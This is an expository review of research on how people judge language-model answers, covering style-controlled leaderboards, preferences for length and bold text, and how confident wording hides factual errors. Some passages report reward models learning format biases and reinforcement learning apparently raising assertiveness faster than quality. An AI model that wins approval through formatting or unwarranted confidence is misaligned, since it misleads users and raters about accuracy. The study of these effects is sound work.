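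Much of the overall pattern comes from differences between models. Bold text raises an answer's odds of winning by 11.0% when the analysis accounts for which model wrote each answer, but by 29.1% when it doesn't, because the models that people prefer also tend to use more bold text. The joint analysis, which includes every model's score and every style feature, matched the actual winner in only 64.2% of the votes used to fit it, compared with 63.5% for format alone.

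Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the joint analysis, it raised the odds by 15.8% when the user voted after a single request and by 3.1% after two or more, while the figure for vocabulary fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. People who have seen how a model handles a correction or a follow-up question may rely less on appearance. Users who choose to continue a conversation may also differ from those who don't. The association with bold text was clear for summaries, advice and code but absent for translation, where there is little reason to use bold.

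The joint adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3, whose answers are plainer, rose 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which uses different votes and a simpler adjustment, showed similar swings. In July 2026, its style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

### Does the adjusted ranking measure ability better?

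Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting the ranking for style weakened its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and doesn't depend on human preference. If style distorts the votes, the adjustment should have strengthened the correlation. On the 38 models they could match exactly, the correlation was 0.717 for the unadjusted ranking, 0.703 after controlling for format, and 0.635 after the full adjustment.

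Format control showed the same pattern on all seven benchmarks they used, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. None of the seven differences was statistically clear, and some were based on as few as ten models. The index also couldn't be used to test the largest changes, because the matched models didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. However, format control slightly improved agreement with four versions of Arena's own ranking, though again the differences were not statistically clear.

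A smaller study also found that controlling for style did not improve the match between human ratings and benchmark progress. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train a chat assistant from the same starting model, then tested the assistants on benchmarks and asked people to vote on their answers. Benchmark progress correlated at 0.73 with the unadjusted human ratings and 0.72 with the style-controlled ones.

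These comparisons count against the idea that style control turns votes into a measure of ability. They don't show that the unadjusted ranking is a better guide to which answers are good, because benchmark scores don't give credit for being easy to follow, which voters may reasonably value.

### Why length leads in one study and bold text in another

Arena reported that length was the dominant factor in votes. Zilinskas and colleagues emphasise bold text and vocabulary, and put length at only +8.3% in their joint analysis. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. When they added only length to the format features, which is close to what Arena did, length had the largest weight in the French data too. Its weight shrank once they added the language measures. One of these, the plain type-token ratio for the whole answer, falls automatically as a text gets longer, so it can account for some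 of the same votes as length.

The two studies also measure differences on different scales. Arena uses the relative difference described above, while Zilinskas and colleagues use the raw difference, one count minus the other. If one pair of answers has 100 and 200 tokens and another has 1,000 and 1,100, the raw difference is 100 tokens for both pairs. On Arena's scale, before the final rescaling, the differences are 0.33 and 0.05.

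Voters seem to respond more to proportional differences in length than to absolute ones. A standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among the shorter half of Compar:IA's answers, but by only 6.3% among the longer half. A raw difference gives 100 extra tokens the same weight in both halves, so it will tend to understate how much length matters for short answers.

The scale affects bold text in the other direction. One bold phrase against none gives the maximum relative difference of 1, and so do 20 against none, although the raw difference is 20 times as large. If people respond to the amount of bold text and not just its presence, only the raw scale can capture that effect.

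Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, though, because Huang and colleagues used Arena's formula on two rounds of their own votes and got a different order of weights each time. In the first round, with 795 votes, lists had a weight of 0.294, bold text 0.223 and length 0.169. In the second, after the agents had trained their models further, length had the largest weight, at 0.394, and bold text's was about zero. Each figure had wide uncertainty, so samples of this size can't establish a stable order. The mix of answers also changed between the rounds, which can shift the weights. Arena's 2024 votes and Compar:IA's differ in language, period and models too.

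The basic preference for longer answers is easier to establish. In the first round of the same study, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

### Is a preference for format a mistake?

People who treat format as a bias argue that bold text adds no information. The same words in a plain paragraph make the same claims, so a voter who switches to the bold version has been swayed by packaging. Scale AI takes this view when it describes its controls as separating substance from superficial presentation. There is direct evidence of such switching by AI judges: in examples from *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), GPT-4 ranked one answer below another, then ranked it above once it had bold text and, in one case, a list. (Reward models can learn the same habit from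 human votes.)

The opposing view is that format helps people read, so style control penalises models for writing clearly. A header shows where to find something, and a numbered list separates the steps of a procedure. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues improved memory and understanding of teaching materials and made them feel less demanding. Choosing between two answers is a different task from learning, but cues that help students probably help other readers too.

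Length raises a similar dispute. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which generally grows with length. A history of the Suez Canal that covers its construction, nationalisation and effect on shipping has to be longer than one that covers only its construction. Adjusting a comparison to equal length removes some of the credit for the extra content.

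In statistical terms, the disagreement is about whether length is a confounder or a mediator. A confounder distorts a comparison from outside, so removing it makes the comparison fairer. A mediator is part of how a cause produces its effect. If a better model writes fuller answers, and people vote for them because they are fuller, then length is part of how ability wins votes. LMSYS introduced its style features as possible confounders, while *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* calls length a mediator. The arithmetic is similar either way, but if length is a mediator, adjusting for it removes part of the advantage that the ranking is supposed to measure.

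### Why more votes can't settle it

Suppose voters care only about how complete an answer is, and not at all about its length. Nobody has measured completeness, so it isn't in the regression. Let δ be the weight voters give to completeness, and let *a* be the average increase in completeness that comes with each unit of extra length. The regression will then report a length weight of roughly

$$\hat{\gamma}\approx\gamma+\delta a$$

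where γ is the true effect of length on votes, in this case zero. If δ is 0.5 and *a* is 0.5, the reported weight is about 0.25, almost exactly the figure Arena found in 2024. A population of voters who liked length for its own sake, with γ at 0.25 and δ at zero, would produce the same number. Collecting ten times as many votes would make the estimate more precise without showing which population had produced it.

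The leaderboard would also treat the two cases identically. A model whose answers were usually one standard deviation longer than its rivals' would lose about 43 points on Arena's rating scale. This would penalize the model for being complete in the first population but correct a bias in the second.

Holding the model's identity fixed only partly separates the effect of format from that of quality. It accounts for stable differences between models, such as when one is more accurate than another and also uses more bold text. But the same model's answers also vary from request to request. It may give full, well-organised answers on subjects it handles well and short, plain ones on others, so format and quality can still be correlated.

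Researchers can also compare only answers that say similar things. *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* did this with three collections of votes, selecting pairs of answers that were close in meaning according to a language model's numerical representations. Richer information raised the odds of being preferred by 88.6% in one collection and 68.3% in another. Clearer presentation raised the odds in two of the three, by 16.0% and 23.7%. This matching reduces differences in content but can't remove them. For example, two accounts of the Suez Canal that differ only in whether it opened in 1867 or 1869 would count as nearly identical in meaning.

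The choice of ranking matters in the training experiment by Huang and colleagues. In the second round, a reference assistant made by NVIDIA had an unadjusted rating of 1,134, well ahead of the assistant that GPT-6 Astra had trained, at 1,041. With style control, they were almost level, at 1,054 and 1,061. Yet when the researchers arranged 65 additional head-to-head contests between the two, people chose NVIDIA's assistant 39 times and the other 18 times. Voters clearly preferred the NVIDIA answers as written, but the votes can't show whether they would still have done so if both assistants had written in the same style.

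Another assistant in the study began with very short answers, at a median of 61 tokens. Its trainer, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, received the human votes and retrained it, and the median rose to 508 tokens. Even with style control applied, the assistant's deficit against NVIDIA's fell from 207 points to 35. Either the style-control formula had underestimated how much people dislike very short answers, or the longer answers were better in ways that a token count doesn't capture.

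### What a randomised experiment would add

In 2024 LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and format, and in 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one. The simplest version would work on an ordinary voting site. Whenever a model produced an answer with bold text, the site would show it either as written or with the bold removed, chosen at random with equal probability. Correct answers, complete answers and refusals would then be equally common in both groups, apart from chance, so any systematic difference in win rates would be an effect of the bold text. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 54.3%, a site would need about 4,200 votes, a small fraction of what Compar:IA has collected.

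Length is harder to randomise than formatting. Software can remove bold text without changing the words, but making an answer longer or shorter requires rewriting it, which may change the content.

The closest thing to such an experiment so far is *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or list structure. GPT-4o then rewrote each result back towards the original, so that both versions in a pair were its rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote determined which version was preferred.

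People favored structure about as much as reward models did. The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, which implies that people chose it in roughly three-quarters of pairs or more. Models and people disagreed considerably more often about length, so people seem to reward padding less than models do. In ordinary training data, where content also varies, annotators picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer had structure. The preference was stronger when content was nearly constant, the opposite of what we would expect if structured answers were chosen only for their better content.

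Two details of the design may have inflated the effect. The instructions asked participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", which signaled that format mattered, and the pairs were so similar that participants often had little else to judge by. The rewriting also didn't always preserve content. In a published example about exercise, the longer version adds jogging and a minimum of 30 minutes a day.

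Even a perfect experiment on votes would show only that format changes them, not whether it should. A list that helps a reader find the right step deserves its extra votes. To learn whether formatting helps or distracts readers, researchers would have to vary an answer's accuracy as well as its format, and measure more than votes. They could show the short history of the Suez Canal in four versions, with a correct or false opening date in plain or formatted text, then ask readers what they had learned and whether anything looked wrong. If formatting helps people check, they should catch the false date more often in the formatted version. If it distracts them, they should catch it less often or vote for the answer anyway.

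## Why fluent and confident answers hide factual errors

The sentences "The Suez Canal opened in 1867" and "The Suez Canal may have opened around 1867" both give the wrong year, and a reader would have to look up the date to find either error. Yet in several experiments, people reported fewer errors when the wording was confident. There are three main explanations for this and for the wider tendency to overlook mistakes in well-written text.

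One reason fluent, confident answers hide factual errors is that checking facts takes time, so a rater in a hurry judges the wording and misses a wrong date. If that were the only reason, people would catch more errors when the evidence was close at hand, and the answer's tone would make no difference.

Another explanation is that people take fluency and confidence as evidence of truth. People who speak easily and firmly about a subject often do know it, and readers may assume the same of a machine. If so, changing the tone of a claim should change how true it seems.

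The halo effect is broader. A reader's overall impression of an answer changes how she judges its separate qualities, including unrelated ones. Someone who dislikes an answer because it is off topic should then also report more factual errors in it.

These explanations are compatible. A rater who doesn't have time to check a date still has to give a rating, and she can judge tone and general impression without extra work.

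### How little factual errors lower a score

In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. The 900 outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, produced by four language models or taken from human-written references. Inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes the meaning of the article, also had little effect on scores. Raters could see the article but had to compare it with the summary, so checking can take effort even without an outside search.

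The regression was a Lasso, which finds the weights β that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\Big(s_i-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j e_{ij}\Big)^2+\alpha\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

Here $s_i$ is the overall score of output *i*, and $e_{ij}$ is 1 if annotators marked error *j* in it. The last term shrinks all the weights towards zero, and α, which was 0.01, controls how strongly. In this standard form, if errors of different kinds occur independently, the size of each weight falls by about α/(*p*(1−*p*)), where *p* is the share of outputs with that error. For an error in 1% of outputs, the reduction is about one point on the five-point scale, so any smaller effect gets a weight of zero. This is another reason to distrust the zero weights for harmful content and bad grammar.

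Annotators marked factual errors in 6% of outputs and refusals in just under 2%, so the regression's penalty would take about 0.18 points off the weight for factual errors and 0.54 off the weight for refusals. Refusals still had the largest weight, so the penalty can't explain why factual errors ranked below them, and it may have made the gap look smaller. The regression also kept selecting the same kinds of error when Hosking and colleagues left out each kind in turn.

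The annotators who marked errors also gave overall scores, and for almost every kind of error, their scores followed the marks more closely than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that a checklist makes people think about the faults on it. The result would also fit the explanation that checking takes effort, since these annotators had already checked and could use what they found. But a halo effect, where an annotator's overall impression influences which errors they mark, would also make one person's marks and score agree.

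### The mismatched-answer test

The clearest evidence of a halo effect came from answers that Hosking and colleagues deliberately paired with the wrong request. The same models wrote these answers, and pairing an answer with the wrong request doesn't change its facts, so they should have been about as accurate as the correctly paired answers.

Annotators rightly marked the mismatched answers as less relevant and less consistent with the request, and rightly reported no extra repetition, refusals or formatting faults. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though neither depends on the request.

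The instructions had told annotators to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and to mark correct but irrelevant information as factual. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators formed a bad first impression of an answer and then assumed it probably contained errors.

Some annotators may have read "factually incorrect" as "not the correct answer to this question". This explains the self-contradiction result less well, though a careless annotator could confuse contradicting the request with contradicting oneself. Either way, asking about each quality separately didn't guarantee that annotators judged it separately. The unaffected qualities are also mostly visible at a glance, which suggests that the halo effect is stronger when a quality is hard to check.

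### Changing the tone of an answer

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models respond either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively, and compared these answers with ones written without such an instruction. Two other instructions asked for simple or complex language. The 1,500 outputs came from the same four models and Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Separate groups of people gave overall scores, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity.

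The hidden instructions could also change how many errors the answers actually contained. To estimate the true rates, the researchers themselves labelled a sample of 300 outputs for each kind of error. They left out refusals because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of outputs with an error according to the crowd, then according to the researchers.

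| Hidden instruction | Factual error | Inconsistency with request | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 / 12.5 | 8.5 / 14.6 | 2.3 / 4.2 |
| None | 4.3 / 20.3 | 5.0 / 15.2 | 3.2 / 5.1 |
| Assertive | 2.2 / 24.6 | 2.6 / 19.3 | 1.2 / 10.5 |

As answers became more assertive in tone, the crowd reported fewer factual errors, while the researchers found more. The crowd reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at about an eleventh of their rate in assertive ones. Checking time alone doesn't predict this difference, because a confident sentence takes no longer to look up than a hesitant one.

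The results in the repetition column are harder to explain by assuming that reviewers treat confidence as evidence of truth. Readers can spot repetition from the text alone, and a confident tone is no evidence against it, but crowdworkers still missed most of the repetition in assertive answers. A halo effect would explain this, since people who liked an answer would tend to overlook all its faults.

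Complex language had no such effect on judgements of truth. The crowd reported factual errors in 5.1% of simple answers and 4.4% of complex ones, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The researchers found errors in 25.0% and 18.6% respectively, so the complex answers may have been somewhat more accurate.

The crowd rates measure the annotators' combined labels, so individual annotators may have caught a larger share of errors than the table suggests. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues took the majority verdict of four annotators and counted a tie as half an error. If they used the same rule here, and each annotator independently caught 30% of errors, the combined labels would include only about 22% of the errors, which is close to the ratio in the row without an instruction.

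Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, and they were testing their own hypothesis when they labelled the outputs. The 300 outputs were spread over five instructions, about 60 for each, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so the study did not compare identical facts in different tones. All the models date from 2023 or earlier. Current models make different mistakes, and people have had three more years to get used to language models.

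### Do people prefer assertive answers?

In the second experiment, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Assertiveness and quality therefore each account for about 46% of the variation in the other. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run in either direction, since people may also perceive a good answer as more assertive. The wording of the question adds to the doubt, because people rated how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and a persuasive answer is almost by definition one that readers think well of.

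At the same level of perceived quality, people rated Llama 2's answers as more assertive than those of the other models. Meta had trained Llama 2 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Cohere's Command 52B was the least assertive for its quality. Cohere had also trained it on human preference scores, but without reinforcement learning against a reward model.

Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning may raise assertiveness faster than quality. The models also differed in size, training data and maker, any of which could explain the gap. Two of the paper's three authors worked at Cohere, whose model did well in the comparison. Still, the contrast shows that an answer can score well without being especially assertive.

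### Newer tests of tone

Later experiments varied tone while holding content fixed. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people a picture, a short scenario, and a model's step-by-step explanation of whether the behaviour in the scenario was morally acceptable. Each person saw one explanation and answered whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers left some explanations free of errors and planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in the others. They then varied only the markers of certainty, such as "might", "likely" or "definitely".

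People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system hardly varied with the wording. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording leads people to scrutinize explanations less without making them trust the system more.

But these rates appear to include the clean explanations, where reporting an error is a false alarm. The rates average 46%, close to the 48% we would expect from all four kinds of explanation together and well below the 58% for flawed ones alone. So confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors in general, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. But the drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that part of it came from people getting worse at detecting errors.

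*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,151 American users of generative AI. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. The answers were about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug, and in half the conditions the answer was wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct amount. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a phrase about whether sources agreed.

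High confidence and correctness each raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, a small effect of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The two did not interact detectably, so a sign of high confidence raised perceived accuracy about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, correctness had a very large effect on trust, and the kind of indicator people had seen no longer mattered. This is what we would expect if people rely on such cues mainly when they don't know whether an answer is right.

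More confident wording did not always make AI responses more persuasive in a preregistered experiment with 304 people. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked participants how strongly they believed a claim, showed them an AI response, and asked again. Low-confidence responses contained hedges, high-confidence ones contained phrases such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones contained neither. On a scale from −100 to 100, beliefs moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points after low-confidence responses, 15.6 after medium-confidence ones and 13.2 after high-confidence ones. Medium-confidence responses were also better than low-confidence ones at getting people to change sides, but high-confidence responses were no better than low-confidence ones.

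Wu and colleagues found that hedging made the main difference and emphatic confidence added nothing, whereas Park and colleagues found the main difference between neutral and confident wording. The tasks may explain this, since finding a flaw in someone's reasoning is different from deciding whether to accept a claim, and a reader may resist "undoubtedly" when it contradicts her own view. The AI was also always right in the fact-checking half of Wu and colleagues' experiment, so people who gave in to it became more accurate, and the share of correct judgements rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. This experiment can't show how tone affects the detection of errors, but it does show that people benefit less from a true answer when it is hedged.

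None of the three experiments used answers from a model released in 2026. That matters less than it did in the study by Hosking and colleagues, because the researchers here controlled the signs of confidence themselves.

### How much confidence is worth as evidence

Relying on confidence isn't irrational in itself. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should change a reader's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{confident})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{confident})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{confident}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{confident}\mid\text{false})}$$

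Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and it is confident in 95% of those. If it is confident in only 20% of its wrong answers, a confident answer has a 95% chance of being right, so the reader learns a lot from the model's confidence. If it is confident in 72% of its wrong answers, the chance is only 84%, barely above the 80% for all answers.

The 72% figure comes from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which examined question answering by frontier models from six laboratories. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and they rated 120 of their 167 wrong answers above 80. A provisional rescoring of which answers were wrong lowers that share to about 50%, which would raise the 84% in the example to 88%. The paper measured confidence by numerical ratings rather than tone, but its results suggest that a model's confidence is weak evidence that it is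 right.

Hedges can help people reject errors if they appear on the wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew which of an AI system's moves were wrong added hedges to exactly those moves. People then accepted 34% of the wrong moves, down from 59%, while their acceptance of correct moves did not change significantly. In a second version, some correct moves were hedged and some wrong moves were not. The misplaced hedges made people rate those correct moves as less likely to be right, and people accepted 62% of the unhedged errors, up from 56%.

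### Fluent mistranslations

Machine translation is an earlier example of how bad wording is easier to notice than false content. A reader who doesn't know the original language can judge whether a translation is fluent, but not whether it is accurate. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) cites a 2017 case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because of a mistranslated Facebook post.

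In a pilot study, 89 people read five news translations that they believed came from a single system. The fourth was either good, fluent but misleading, or clumsy but closer in meaning to the original. After reading each translation, participants rated their trust in the system, then saw a human translation of the same passage and rated their trust again.

In a study by Martindale and Carpuat, a clumsy translation cut people's average trust in the translation system from 3.50 to 2.31, although trust recovered as soon as they saw another good translation. A fluent but misleading translation lowered trust by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Martindale and Carpuat had predicted that the misleading translation would reduce trust more, because they expected people to feel deceived.

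Trust in the misleading translation did not fall after people saw the human translation, which should have made the error easy to find. It went from 3.00 to 3.11, a difference well within what chance could produce. This looks like evidence that the effort of checking is not a complete explanation, but people still had to compare the two passages and notice the conflict. Nobody told them that the machine had been wrong, and the researchers did not test whether they had understood the human translation.

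The pilot also used only one example of each kind of error. The clumsy translation was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise attentive readers misunderstood it, so they may have been reacting to confusion as well as style. It was also fairly inaccurate, so the contrast is less clean than the labels suggest.

More recent work on polished prose is mixed. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed texts about artificial sweeteners repeatedly from one AI model to another, then asked people to rate the originals and the results. People rated the final versions as more credible whether the original was hedged or assertive, but their intentions to act on them did not change to match. Rewriting can alter content as well as polish, so fluency may not be the only cause. *Assessing Factors that Impact AI Response Trustworthiness* (Raymond, 2025) found that readers trusted AI answers significantly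 more when they had citations, but not when they had a professional style. Neither the accuracy index nor eye movements differed clearly between the groups.

### Programmers who could check

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave 12 programmers real questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. Each question came with an accepted human answer and one from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, in the same visual format. The programmers could run code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, which left roughly two minutes per answer, including rating it.

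Across 56 pairs of ChatGPT and human answers, participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained misinformation. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the study were wrong, so about 62.5% of those preferred answers would have been wrong even if participants had ignored correctness. They preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so chance could easily explain the difference. Participants also preferred the human answers overall and rated them as more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's.

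Participants failed to recognise 39.34% of the incorrect answers as incorrect. In interviews, seven of the 12 said ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although a statistical test found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting errors in answers about it. A moderate link could fail to reach significance in a sample this small.

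The effort of checking also played a part. Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors they could confirm only by running code or reading long documentation. Ten of the 12 participants looked for mistakes by reading the answer and asking whether the reasoning made sense, a test that a fluent wrong answer can pass. Seven searched for unfamiliar terms or read documentation. All of them tested at least some code.

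Park and colleagues planted errors in explanations that people could check against a picture beside the text. People reported an error in 66.3% of explanations with invented details and 69.0% of those with contradictions, but only 39.4% of those with omissions, compared with 15.5% of explanations with no planted error. An omission leaves no suspicious phrase to look at, so readers have to work out what is missing. People who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much as those who had read an explanation without one (3.12 against 3.23 out of 7), while those who caught an error rated their trust at 1.99.

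### Labels that name the author

Readers can also rely on a statement about who wrote an answer instead of checking the answer itself. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people without medical backgrounds to each read 12 health questions and answers. Professionals wrote half the answers and GPT-4o wrote the other half, and experts checked that the two sets were comparable in length, format and relevance. The researchers labelled each answer "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated" regardless of its real source, so different readers saw the same text under different labels.

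People trusted answers more when GPT-4o had written them, but less when they were labeled as AI. GPT-4o's answers averaged 3.85 out of 5 for trust, and the professionals' answers averaged 3.62. The label made a smaller difference, with averages of 3.80 for answers labeled as human and 3.67 for those labeled as AI. GPT-4o's answers labeled as human had the highest average, 3.92.

In an eye-tracking study by Sun and colleagues, participants fixated more on the label when it named a human, and more on the answer when it named an AI. The researchers interpret this as closer scrutiny of text that people believe a machine wrote. But they measured trust, not error detection, so the extra attention participants gave the answers may not have helped them catch errors. The study also covered only health questions and two plain labels.

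Some users say that signs of confidence can help them decide how much to check an answer. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people before their experiment, and one said that a confidence rating could help decide "how much research I should put in myself". Another assumed that a very confident system had already verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to. In a separate survey of 1,000 American users, nearly 95% said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. If the rest save their effort for answers that look doubtful, a confidently stated date is among the last things they will check.

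## What editors and code reviewers look at and change

An editor's log shows which words in an answer she objected to, whereas a preference rater records only which answer she likes better. Edits can also provide unusually clean comparisons for training. If an editor replaces 1867 with 1869 in a history of the Suez Canal, the two versions differ only in the date, so a reward model trained on them can't learn to score the edited version higher because of its length, layout or tone.

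An edit log can't show whether an editor approved the words she left alone or missed a fault in them. To find out, someone else has to check the text and mark any remaining faults.

### Professional writers and AI prose

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. About three-quarters of the paragraphs were literary fiction, and the rest were travel and food writing, personal essays and advice. The resulting collection, LAMP, contains 8,035 edits, or between seven and eight per paragraph. A batch of 25 paragraphs typically took three hours, about seven minutes per paragraph.

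The researchers first asked eight writers to edit 200 paragraphs and describe each problem in their own words. They merged the 50 descriptions into seven categories, keeping a category only if at least four writers had raised it. In the full collection, awkward word choice and phrasing accounted for 28% of edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary or redundant exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The remaining 17% or so covered purple prose (overly elaborate language), lack of specific detail and inconsistent tense. Nearly three-quarters of the edits replaced wording, 18% mainly cut it and 8% mainly added to it.

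None of LAMP's seven categories covers factual accuracy, but that doesn't show that editors neglect facts in general. The task was creative writing, and a fictional paragraph contains almost no facts to check. The 193 travel and food paragraphs could contain false claims about real places, but the writers' job was to improve the prose, and the only suitable label for a factual correction was "Other". They used that label ten times in all, for problems such as mixed metaphors.

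Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, and their logs differ. One averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two 6.0 and 6.3. In one paragraph, all three objected to numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and rewrote it, while the third called it redundant and deleted it. Two also objected to "an unsettling sense of mystery" in the same paragraph, but one left it alone. Anyone who had only that writer's log would assume the writer had approved the phrase.

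To find out whether the edits improved the prose, 12 of the writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, one edited by a writer, and one that the model behind the original had edited using examples from LAMP. Three people ranked each set, and nobody ranked a paragraph they had worked on. The average rank was 1.5 for the writers' versions, 1.99 for the models' edits and 2.51 for the unedited text. The judges had all learned the same seven categories while editing, so the ranking shows that these writers shared a standard, but other readers may not share it.

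For half of the sets, the researchers told the model which passages a writer had marked, and for the other half the model had to find weak passages itself. Its edits had the same average rank either way. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the model has trouble rewriting weak passages, not finding them. The false canal date, by contrast, is harder to find than to correct.

### How Beemo's instructions remove errors from the record

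For *Beemo*, a dataset for testing software that detects AI-written text, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) gave 25 experienced editors the output of ten openly available models, including summaries, rewritten passages and answers to questions. They told the editors to check factual claims, correct them from common knowledge where possible, and supply links for anything they searched for online.

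The instructions also recommended changing 20% to 40% of a text. If the facts needed substantial repair, editors were to discard the text by pressing a button marked "Too bad", since a real user would probably ask the model for a better answer. A second button, "Already perfect", let them skip a text with nothing to edit. Artemova and colleagues left texts marked with either button out of the dataset, which contains 2,187 edited answers.

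These rules remove factual errors from the dataset in two ways. The most inaccurate answers are left out because editors reject them. An answer with one plausible false date is also left out if the editor notices nothing wrong and marks it as perfect. Suppose 30 answers in a batch of 100 contain factual errors. Editors reject 10 of them, correct 12 and miss the errors in 8, 3 of which they mark as perfect. The dataset then has 12 answers with factual corrections and 5 with errors that look like approved text. A researcher who counts the corrections would conclude that 12 answers had been wrong.

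The edits that remain are also hard to interpret, because editors rewrote much more than the instructions recommended. On average they changed about 70% of a text, and some reported that rewriting a whole section worked better than repairing parts of it. In one example, a model listed the colours in the electronic game Simon as red, blue, orange and green. The editor changed "orange" to "yellow", which fixed the only factual error, but also reworded the sentence and added another explaining how to play. Software that compares the two versions would list all these changes without identifying which one corrected the error.

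In a survey of 14 of the editors, factual errors were among the common problems they named, alongside inconsistent formatting, repetitive wording and unnatural flow. So they did notice false claims, although the dataset can't show what share of them they caught. (Some editing tools, such as InkSync, also warn writers about possible factual errors.)

### Correcting meaning and correcting language

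Post-editors correct machine translations with the original text beside them. If they understand both languages and the subject, they can check the meaning of every sentence without an outside search. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who corrected French translations of English research abstracts on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. One group had 16 specialists in that field, and the other had four people from translation and linguistics, whom the study calls translators.

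Both groups edited the same 24 machine translations from DeepL, Systran and eTranslation. The researchers then marked errors in the machine output and in both edited versions, using a scheme adapted from schemes for professional translation.

| What the editor did | Specialists | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a faulty passage | 255 | 194 |
| Changed a faulty passage but left it wrong | 30 | 33 |
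| Left a faulty passage alone | 68 | 131 |
| Replaced correct wording with other correct wording | 99 | 49 |
| Replaced correct wording with an error | 33 | 26 |

The specialists left 19% of faulty passages untouched, and the translators left 37%. The specialists also made more unnecessary changes and slightly more changes that introduced errors. But they made more changes altogether, so the proportion that damaged correct text was about the same in both groups, at 8% and 9%.

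Minder and colleagues give two possible reasons why the translators changed less. Translators learn to make only necessary corrections when post-editing, and these translators may also have lacked the knowledge to recognise errors in a technical text. The first reason could explain why they made fewer unnecessary changes, but it doesn't easily explain why they left so many real errors.

Most errors in the machine output were language errors, which include wrong technical terms. They made up about three-quarters of the errors from DeepL and eTranslation and about 90% of those from Systran. The rest were mostly errors of content transfer, such as omissions and distortions of meaning. After editing, the specialists' versions had 1.6 terminology errors per text, compared with 2.6 in the translators' versions. However, errors of meaning made up a larger share of the errors that remained in the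 specialists' versions, and omissions and overly literal phrasing were among the most common.

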